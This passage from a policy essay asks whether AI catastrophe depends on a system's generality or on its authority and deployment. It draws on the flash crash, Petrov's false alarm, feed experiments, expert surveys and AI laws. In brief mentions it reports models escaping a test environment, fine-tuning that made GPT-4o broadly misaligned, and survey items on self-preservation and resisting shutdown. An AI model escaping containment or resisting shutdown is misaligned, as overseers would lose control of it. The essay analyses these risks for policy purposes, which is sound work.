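The main example of an accumulative catastrophe is a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has spread false information, eliminated many jobs and made mass surveillance routine. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust what they read or hear can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI application causes the collapse, but many of the systems involved are general assistants and agents, so the scenario does not show that narrow systems alone could cause such a collapse.

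One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide. However, most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. Connections between countries also helped them share vaccines.

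An institution can also supply the planning and strategic awareness that an AI system lacks. In Karnofsky's scenario, for example, a team uses AI tools to take control. The people behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, chose the target and planned the attack, while the worm itself had no understanding of politics. A defender of Carlsmith could reply that the people and the software together still meet his three conditions for dangerous power-seeking. But it matters in practice whether people do the planning, because they have to communicate and obtain resources, which others may notice, and they can direct only so many systems at once.

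This argument better supports the claim that a dangerous system need not be an agent than the claim that it could be narrow. A government that wanted to disempower everyone else would probably need help with hacking, persuasion and military strategy. A system that could help with all of these would be general, even if it only followed orders.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value in 36 minutes, according to Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025). Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and regained their value within seconds, according to IT Brew (2025). Prices had largely recovered by around 3 pm, and the market closed only 3% down from the previous day.

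A joint report by two US regulators traced the crash to an automated sale of 75,000 contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. If volume rose from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, for example, the program would sell 18,000 a minute instead of 9,000. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash this sale explains.

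These programs were narrow, and the one that started the sale followed a simple rule and was hardly AI. They were allowed to trade without human approval, and they acted too fast for people to intervene. Another automatic rule stopped the fall in the contracts by pausing trading for five seconds when the exchange's computers detected a danger of further steep falls. Prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

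The London School of Economics cites estimates that algorithms now carry out 60 to 70% of trades. Lawfare reports that Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has predicted a correlated failure in which many firms' reliance on one model or source of data causes a financial crisis, possibly as early as the late 2020s.

Databases of AI incidents are also incomplete. The International Monetary Fund linked a sharp fall in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024 to algorithmic trading, but Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok found no record of it in existing databases. They say that these databases, which rely on news reports and volunteers, systematically miss such events.

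### Nuclear warnings and military decisions

The best-known false alarm about nuclear war also involved a very narrow system. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

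The system was not AI, and it could only warn people. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles either, and historians disagree about how close the incident came to starting a war. But the incident does show the value of having a person check a warning before anyone responds. The risk of war can depend on that check even when the system stays equally narrow. Suppose a system gives one convincing false alarm a year. If it could launch missiles itself, we would expect an accidental war after about a year. If officers checked every alarm and recognised 99% of the false ones, we would expect one about every 100 years, or about every ten years if they came to trust the system too much and recognised only 90%.

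Governments have considered removing people from this process. Nielsen cites Dead Hand, a Soviet system for striking back automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, the version the Soviet Union built still required officers in a bunker to order the launch. In 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

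In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. But they warn that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could cause mass death, and that a flawed, less intelligent system is more likely to do so. Sceptics about rogue AI can therefore still worry about narrow systems with too much authority.

Evidence from current wars mostly concerns systems that advise people. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and that the program had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds checking a target, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked.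 The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that analysts consult.

If the officers' account is accurate, a narrow tool had much of the influence of an agent because people approved its output almost automatically. Petrov, by contrast, had separate reasons to doubt the warning and could check it against radar.

Militaries may also use general models in planning. In 2026, Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran simulated nuclear crises with three leading language models. A model used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. The models had little reason to think real lives were at stake, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would advise a real government. The games also included no human players or narrow systems for comparison, so they can't show whether generality made escalation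 more likely.

### Recommendation feeds

A feed algorithm has a narrower job than a chatbot, since it only has to predict which posts will hold someone's attention and rank them. It makes a vast number of these choices without human approval, each in a fraction of a second, but any effect on politics would take weeks or years to appear.

The largest experiment on feed algorithms found little effect on political attitudes. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the sites and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not measurably change. However, Meta, which owns both sites, had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithm might have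 done more harm at other times.

More recent experiments have found effects. During the 2024 US election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited about 1,250 users of X and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved these posts up or down. Users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer of the posts, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in these feelings in the United States.

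In another experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on made users' opinions on several political issues more conservative, but turning it off did not move them back. The researchers suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. The result suggests that removing a system may not undo its effects, which matters for the accumulative argument.

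These results support part of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's pathway, because they show that the content of a feed can change people's attitudes, at least on some platforms and for a short time. None of the experiments tested whether such changes make a country worse at handling a pandemic. The experiments also compared people within a society that already had algorithmic feeds, so they could miss effects on journalists, politicians and everyone else who adapts to what the algorithms reward.

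| System | Breadth | Authority | Speed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs in 2010 | One task | Traded without approval | Seconds to minutes | An automatic pause, returning buyers and cancelled trades |
| Soviet missile warning | One task | Could only warn | Minutes | An officer's judgement, then radar |
| Lavender, as reported | One task | Recommended targets | About 20 seconds to review each | Brief human checks, which probably missed many errors |
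| Recommendation feeds | One task | Ordered posts without approval | Fractions of a second for each choice, weeks or years for social effects | Unclear; probably people's settled opinions and other sources of information |

All four systems were narrow, but their authority, the checks on them and the speed of their effects varied greatly. A market could fall before anyone understood why, so it needed a mechanism to halt trading automatically. The effects of feeds build up slowly, which gives people time to respond but also means they may not agree on the cause.

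### From these cases to extinction

Critics can fairly say that the record consists of ordinary accidents and injustices. Some were deadly or expensive, but none came close to destroying humanity, except perhaps the false alarm, which ended without a shot being fired. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could weaken democracy, social trust and the free press. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also point out that Kasirzadeh's scenario still relies largely on people such as cyberattackers, whereas they are concerned with companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests.

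A record of recovery is less reassuring for nuclear war than for share prices. Markets have fallen many times, so economists can study how they recover. Nobody could study an accidental nuclear war that had ended civilisation, so the record would contain only near misses whether the risk was high or low. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting from 1983 to 2026 without such a war would still be about 65%, though the chance of avoiding one for a century would be only about 37%.

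An accidental nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how smoke from burning cities could cool the planet and cause widespread famine, possibly leading to extinction. Nielsen notes that experts debate whether a nuclear exchange could destroy humanity. But this route to catastrophe has fewer steps than the one from feeds to a pandemic, because a narrow warning system could directly help to start the war.

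The evidence for the slower route is weaker at every stage. Defenders need to show that AI weakens institutions, that weaker institutions handle shocks much worse, and that some of those shocks would then be impossible to recover from. The feed experiments are relevant only to the first claim. COVID-19 makes the second plausible, since governments needed the public to cooperate. There is hardly any evidence for the third, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test how the disruptions would combine.

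Critics and defenders could settle part of their disagreement by studying how societies recover from disasters. If those with unreliable news and divided legislatures recover almost as well as others, feeds are probably a minor risk factor. If they recover much worse, even a small effect of feeds on trust could matter, because it would apply to many kinds of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and keep functioning, through measures such as early-warning systems and support for a free press. These measures would help either way, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

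### Whether safety depends on deployment

The cases above fit the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) that people usually can't judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how it will be used. For example, a model asked to write an email about an urgent deadline may have no information about whether the attached file is a work document or malicious software. To make it refuse all such requests from criminals, its developer would have to make it refuse office workers too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend putting most defences elsewhere, such as in the programs that scan incoming email.

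Engineers have long taken a similar approach to machines. McDermid, Jia and Habli call it "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). To assess a driverless car, engineers consider the roads, speed limits and weather it will face. Safety work on frontier language models is mostly "upstream", meaning that it examines abilities such as evading human control before anyone has chosen a particular use. The upstream approach makes more sense for a model with thousands of possible uses than for a missile detector, which has only one.

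Narayanan and Kapoor make their claim mainly about misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allow exceptions, such as material depicting child sexual abuse, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to them, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules for or against either are unhelpful. The 2026 test incidents support this reply. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, whereas a trading program from 2010 could not have got out of its market in this way. Once the restrictions on the models' deployment had failed, only their own behaviour remained to prevent harm.

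Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to demand reliable performance in minor roles before they trust AI with important decisions. Driverless cars developed roughly this way, but the Soviet warning satellites had entered service only the year before Petrov's false alarm. Military rivals have a strong reason to deploy systems early. *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI, so its optimistic conclusions don't cover the narrow systems with the most obvious route to mass death.

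Nielsen agrees that safety can't come from the model alone, but is much more pessimistic. He thinks the main danger is the power that advanced AI confers, whether people or machines use it. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing nearly everyone. A perfectly obedient AI could help someone find one. Nielsen accepts that this is really a worry about scientific ingenuity. He assumes an AI that outperforms people in most fields because it could find such recipes much faster. But a recipe could also come from a narrow system, such as a specialised biological model in expert hands, and once people knew it, they might not need AI to use it.

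He also doubts that people can simply switch off harmful systems, citing social media as an example. Facebook and X are so much a part of society, and benefit so many powerful people, that turning them off would be hard even if they did more harm than good. Owners, advertisers and users have reasons to protect a feed algorithm even though it has no plan to protect itself.

Nielsen thinks that dealing with problems as they arise has worked well for most technologies and will continue to do so for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to work for longer. After the flash crash, for example, regulators could study what had happened and add circuit breakers before the next one. This approach would not work for a system whose first serious failure started a nuclear war.

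## What AI experts believe about tools and agents

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued in 2012 about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent, but their exchange doesn't show how common each view is among people who work on AI. Field (2025) asked some of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

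Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where Field carried out the project. Field used Claude to extract the main objections from 42 interviews about existential risk, then turned the top nine into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

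| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
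| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

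Safety researchers differed from academics and industry respondents much more on whether people can control AI than on whether AI will have self-preservation drives. All three groups leaned towards expecting such drives, and their averages were within 0.36 of each other. But safety researchers firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off, while the other two groups were close to neutral. Industry respondents were the most inclined to see future AIs as tools and to call the risks overstated, but they were also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time.

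The averages in these comparisons are consistent with groups of only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. If one of the seven safety researchers switched from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the group's average would rise by 0.57, which is more than the gap between safety researchers and academics on whether AIs will be tools. The gap on turning AI off is larger, and about three safety researchers would have to switch to close it. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship, whose members had already chosen to work on these risks, so they may not represent the field.

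The low response rate makes the overall percentages uncertain too. If only half of the people who didn't reply think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, then about 53% of everyone invited thinks so, compared with 77% of those who replied.

### Two clusters of belief

Field then looked at which answers went together and found two clusters. In the first, "AI as controllable tool", people who think future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think the risks are overstated and people can turn off a misbehaving system. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expect self-preservation drives to emerge also tend to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

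These are clusters of beliefs, and a person can hold some from each. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The first cluster includes the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the second includes the belief that researchers should be concerned about them. The shares of respondents who agreed with each add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two beliefs are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve research.

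The clusters also correlated with whether and when respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that people can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Believing that AI can always be turned off may make people more eager for AGI, or their eagerness may make them readier to believe it.

The cluster names combine two separate questions, whether AI will have goals and whether people can control it. A driverless car, for example, is an agent that people can probably control, so it doesn't fit well into either cluster.

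None of the survey's nine statements mentions narrow systems. Most refer to AGI, "future AIs" or "advanced AI". Someone who thinks that AI will never have goals, but that a simple program could start a nuclear war, would agree both that AIs will be tools and that researchers should be concerned. The survey therefore measures disagreement about goals and control, but not whether experts think existential risk depends on generality or on application.

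A few respondents discussed how AI is used in their written comments. One doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI but thought people could certainly use AI where it was inappropriate, for example by letting a neural network control a vehicle directly. Another thought the main misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from harms that accumulate slowly, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

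### Whether concern follows knowledge

Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. Field found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. Of those who knew it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves) thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who did not know it.

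Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But concerned people may also read more about safety, and people who study safety for a living are likely to be both concerned and well read. Suppose 100 people answer a survey. Ten are safety researchers, who all know the theory, and nine of them are worried. Of the other 90, ten know the theory and 80 don't, and half of each group is worried. Then 70% of those who know the theory are worried, compared with 50% of those who don't, even though knowing it makes no difference outside the safety profession.

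Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Although 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives, only 21% knew the theory behind them reasonably well, so at least 30% expected these drives without knowing the theory well.

One part of the survey could test cause and effect. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their views again. The warnings had no clear effect. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It is also weak evidence about the effect of knowing a subject well, because respondents read for only a few minutes.

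Hearing the arguments at greater length did change some people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

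Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than newcomers, which seems to count against the idea that people worry more as they learn more. But people who knew little and weren't worried had less reason to attend, so a link that exists elsewhere might not have shown up in this audience. The rise in concern after the talk is better evidence that hearing the arguments makes people more worried, at least for an hour. However, there was no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree.

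The link between knowledge of AI and concern about it also depends on how researchers measure knowledge. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 US adults, found that 79% of those who scored highly on a quiz about AI's abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the quiz treated as correct the claims that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe these claims will tend both to score higher and to worry more, so the link is partly a result of the quiz's design. When people rated their own knowledge instead, those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were among the most likely to support unrestricted development.

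### What divides the two sides

Surveys often record experts' conclusions without their reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to recover those reasons from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break down what each guest said into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a point that would still divide the speakers if they agreed on everything else.

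On average, about 40% of the roots of disagreement concerned causes, such as whether intelligence brings a drive for power. Another 26% were forecasts, 19% were current or historical facts, 11% were values and about 4% were definitions. Facts made up 39% of the premises, so speakers disagreed about them much less often than they mentioned them.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, leaving time to add safeguards, and expects good AI systems to stop any that go rogue. Yampolskiy expects systems to rewrite themselves in ways that nobody can guarantee are safe, and says there is no second chance after an existential disaster. More facts about today's models would help settle their disagreement only if those facts also showed how future models will develop.

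The small share for definitions is surprising, because how we classify a system like AlphaFold depends so much on what counts as one task. But speakers often take definitions for granted. The language models had to infer about 40% of the definitional premises and could easily have missed others.

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the mechanism they relied on. Twelve speakers warned that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Eight argued that AI systems are tools and that the danger comes from the people who direct them, and five argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans. Only one argued that people could avoid existential risk by building narrow, controllable systems. Speakers more often cited narrowness as a reason to think the danger was distant. Ten saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future,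 partly because they considered progress narrow and gradual.

These counts describe the guests of one podcast, many of whom aren't AI researchers, and a guest may hold a view without mentioning it. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check the later comparisons.

### Surveys about general and specialised AI

Other recent surveys address the difference between general and narrow AI more closely, but do not test it directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The survey listed developers of general-purpose AI separately from developers of specialised AI. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the experts rated general-purpose developers as highly or primarily responsible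 for dealing with them.

The responsibility ratings don't show that the experts thought generality caused the risks, because the researchers defined responsibility to include the ability to fix a problem and the duty to act, as well as any part in causing it. A large company could get a high rating because it has the money and staff to help. The experts also didn't estimate how each risk would change if the same system could do fewer tasks.

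The experts' estimates suggest that they worry about more than loss of control. They gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would have catastrophic results within five years if organisations took no further precautions, and about 17% for misaligned AI. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so these figures are not estimates of existential risk.

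Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Nearly 25% of the answers concerned how people use it, including malicious use and overuse, while about 3% named existential risk. One respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about people using much less intelligent systems for their own benefit. Another feared that humans would lose power as the "agency, capability, and generality" of AI increased. The first view is close to saying that the risk depends on how AI is used, and the second to saying that it depends on how general AI is, but Karanam doesn't report how many people held each view.

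The 3% figure doesn't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely, because someone can take that risk seriously and still worry more about jobs or fake news. In an older survey, run in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart asked AI researchers for probabilities. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

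Polls of the public have similar gaps. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 56% of adults thought expert-level AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once people had confirmed it was safe and controllable, and 64% thought the same of superhuman AI. But the pollsters described expert-level AI as autonomous, highly skilled and able to do a wide range of tasks, so people could have objected to any of these properties. The pollsters didn't ask about a narrow system for comparison.

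The public also seems to care about how much authority AI has. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Americans are much less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI that they use themselves. A narrow program that approves loans could cause this discomfort as easily as a general one.

Researchers could separate the effects of generality and authority by asking experts to rate systems that differ in only one of them. For example, experts could rate the existential risk from a program that only manages electricity supplies and from a general agent that is equally good at that job. They would rate each system twice, first as an adviser to the people who run a national grid and then in direct control of it. If experts think authority matters most, their ratings should rise more when a system moves from advice to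 control than when the general agent replaces the narrow program. If they think generality matters most, they should rate the general agent as more dangerous even when it only gives advice.

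## How laws and risk frameworks sort AI systems

Every AI law needs a trigger, a test that decides which systems it covers, and lawmakers have to choose one before experts agree on whether generality or authority matters more. Legislators have tried four main kinds, based on a system's use, its breadth and the computing power used to train it, its developer's size, and its dangerous capabilities.

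Some legislators have started from the division between narrow tools and general models. A document from the California State Assembly sorts recent bills into two groups. The first covers automated decision systems, relatively simple tools whose predictions guide decisions in areas such as hiring, health care and criminal justice. The danger the document describes from these tools is that they automate discrimination and wrongly deny people opportunities. The second group covers frontier models, the most advanced general models. A missile-warning program or a model that designs viruses fits poorly into either group.

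### What people use a system for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known law that sorts systems by use. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, which obliges developers to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. These uses include hiring, education, credit, policing, border control and the safety of electricity, gas and water supplies. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift.

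Article 6 of the Act exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The Act's examples of such tasks are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicates among applications. The Act also exempts some programs that improve work a person has already finished or prepare material for a person to assess. None of these exemptions covers a program that profiles people.

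This exemption depends on how much a system influences a decision, not on how many tasks it can do. A program that only scores job applicants is narrow, but it is high-risk because the score helps decide who gets the job. A general chatbot could be exempt if an employer used it only to find duplicate applications.

Procedural tasks can still affect people. Suppose a program marks 200 job applications as duplicates and is wrong about 50 of them. If staff delete the marked applications without checking them, 50 people lose their chance at the job, which checking each one would prevent. The harm depends on how the employer uses the program, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt.

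A law that sorts AI systems by use covers only the uses that lawmakers thought of and had the power to regulate. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the missile-warning system that Petrov distrusted. Its high-risk list also leaves out share trading and the ranking of social media posts. Other European laws partly cover these two uses. Financial rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their feeds. But nobody has to assess how an unreliable feed and an unreliable trading program might make the same crisis worse.

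The first substantive amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the Annex III rules will now apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products. The amendment left the timetable for general models largely unchanged. ComplexDiscovery reported in advance that the EU's AI Office was still due to gain its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. At the end of 2026, the EU can therefore enforce its rules for general models, but most of its rules for high-risk uses don't apply yet.

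### Breadth and computing power

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, regardless of their use. Its definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This does not settle what counts as one task, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough numerical test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models that exceed this threshold but can do only a few things, such as transcribing speech, do not meet the definition.

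Developers can estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of items in the training data

Evo 2, the genome model behind some of the AI-designed viruses, has about 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training it took about 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion operations, or 2.2 × 10²⁴. This is 22 times the Commission's threshold, but Evo 2 doesn't meet the test's other condition because it produces DNA sequences, not language or pictures. The International AI Safety Report classifies Evo 2 as general-purpose AI. The Commission's test is only indicative, so a regulator could also decide that Evo 2 does enough distinct things to qualify.

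The Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks to examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may consider how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is, which tools it can use and how many people it reaches. These criteria are closer to the properties that matter than the number of operations is.

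California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also combines a test of generality with a training compute threshold, but sets the threshold higher. It covers foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A specialised biological model could cause the first kind of incident and remain outside the law, because SB 53 covers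 only foundation models.

Some proposals cover AI systems regardless of how general they are. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a federal bill that would cover any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, whether it is a chatbot or a protein model. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

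Lawmakers like computing power because developers can calculate it before they release a model, or even before they train it, while nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do. But the computing power used in training is a poor measure of what the resulting model can do. A company could use 10²⁶ operations to train a chess program without producing anything dangerous. A threshold also gets weaker as training methods improve. If developers halve the operations needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and California's law would no longer cover it even though it was just as capable. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

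LawAI, a research institute, defended thresholds in comments on a draft Californian report. It compared them to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which is somewhat arbitrary but still useful, and supported updating them over time. It also pointed out that the risks of foundation models cut across sectors. This is the best argument for rules that don't depend on use. A hospital regulator can judge an AI system that reads scans, but may have no reason to ask whether the system's base model could help with a cyberattack.

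### When a company modifies a model

A company that turns a general model into a parcel assistant is usually not subject to the rules for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on the duties of a model developer only if its modification uses more than about a third of the operations used in the original training. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would need to use more than 10²⁵, far more than it takes to teach a model about parcels. The original developer remains responsible for the base model. Similarly, under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough computing power of its own to pass the threshold.

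This arrangement makes sense for the parcel company, which could hardly test a frontier model for its ability to help with weapons. But a small modification can have large effects. Betley's team made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples, a tiny fraction of its original training data. Under a rule that measures modifications by their size, that change would count as unimportant, and an expensive but harmless one, such as teaching the model ten more languages, would count as much more serious.

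### A lower threshold for biology

A US rule treated one narrow field, biology, as especially dangerous. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

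The lower threshold for biological models made a practical difference. ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which was ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. Evo 2, released the month after the revocation, would also have passed the biological threshold. Both models are well below the thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

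The order treated specialised models as potentially dangerous at sizes that would be ordinary for a chatbot. But it still used the kind and quantity of training data as a rough proxy for danger, so developers would have had to report a model trained only on plant proteins but not a smaller one trained on dangerous viruses.

The word "mainly" also left a gap. Suppose a company trained a general model with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of them on biological sequences. Those 10²⁴ biological operations would have been ten times the lower threshold, but neither threshold would have applied, because the training was not mainly biological and the total was below 10²⁶. A rule could close this gap by counting the operations used on biological data in any model, although developers would then have to track operations separately for each kind of data.

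### The size of the developer

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers that build large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to frontier developers above the same revenue threshold, but smaller ones have some duties too.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford lawyers, testers and security staff, but a poor measure of danger. If two companies released identical models, and one earned $600 million a year and the other $400 million, New York's rules would apply only to the first. Because the revenue test is an extra condition, it can exempt systems from the law but can't extend the law to narrow ones. A giant pharmaceutical company that built a powerful protein-design model would meet the revenue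 test, but the law wouldn't cover it because the model isn't a frontier model.

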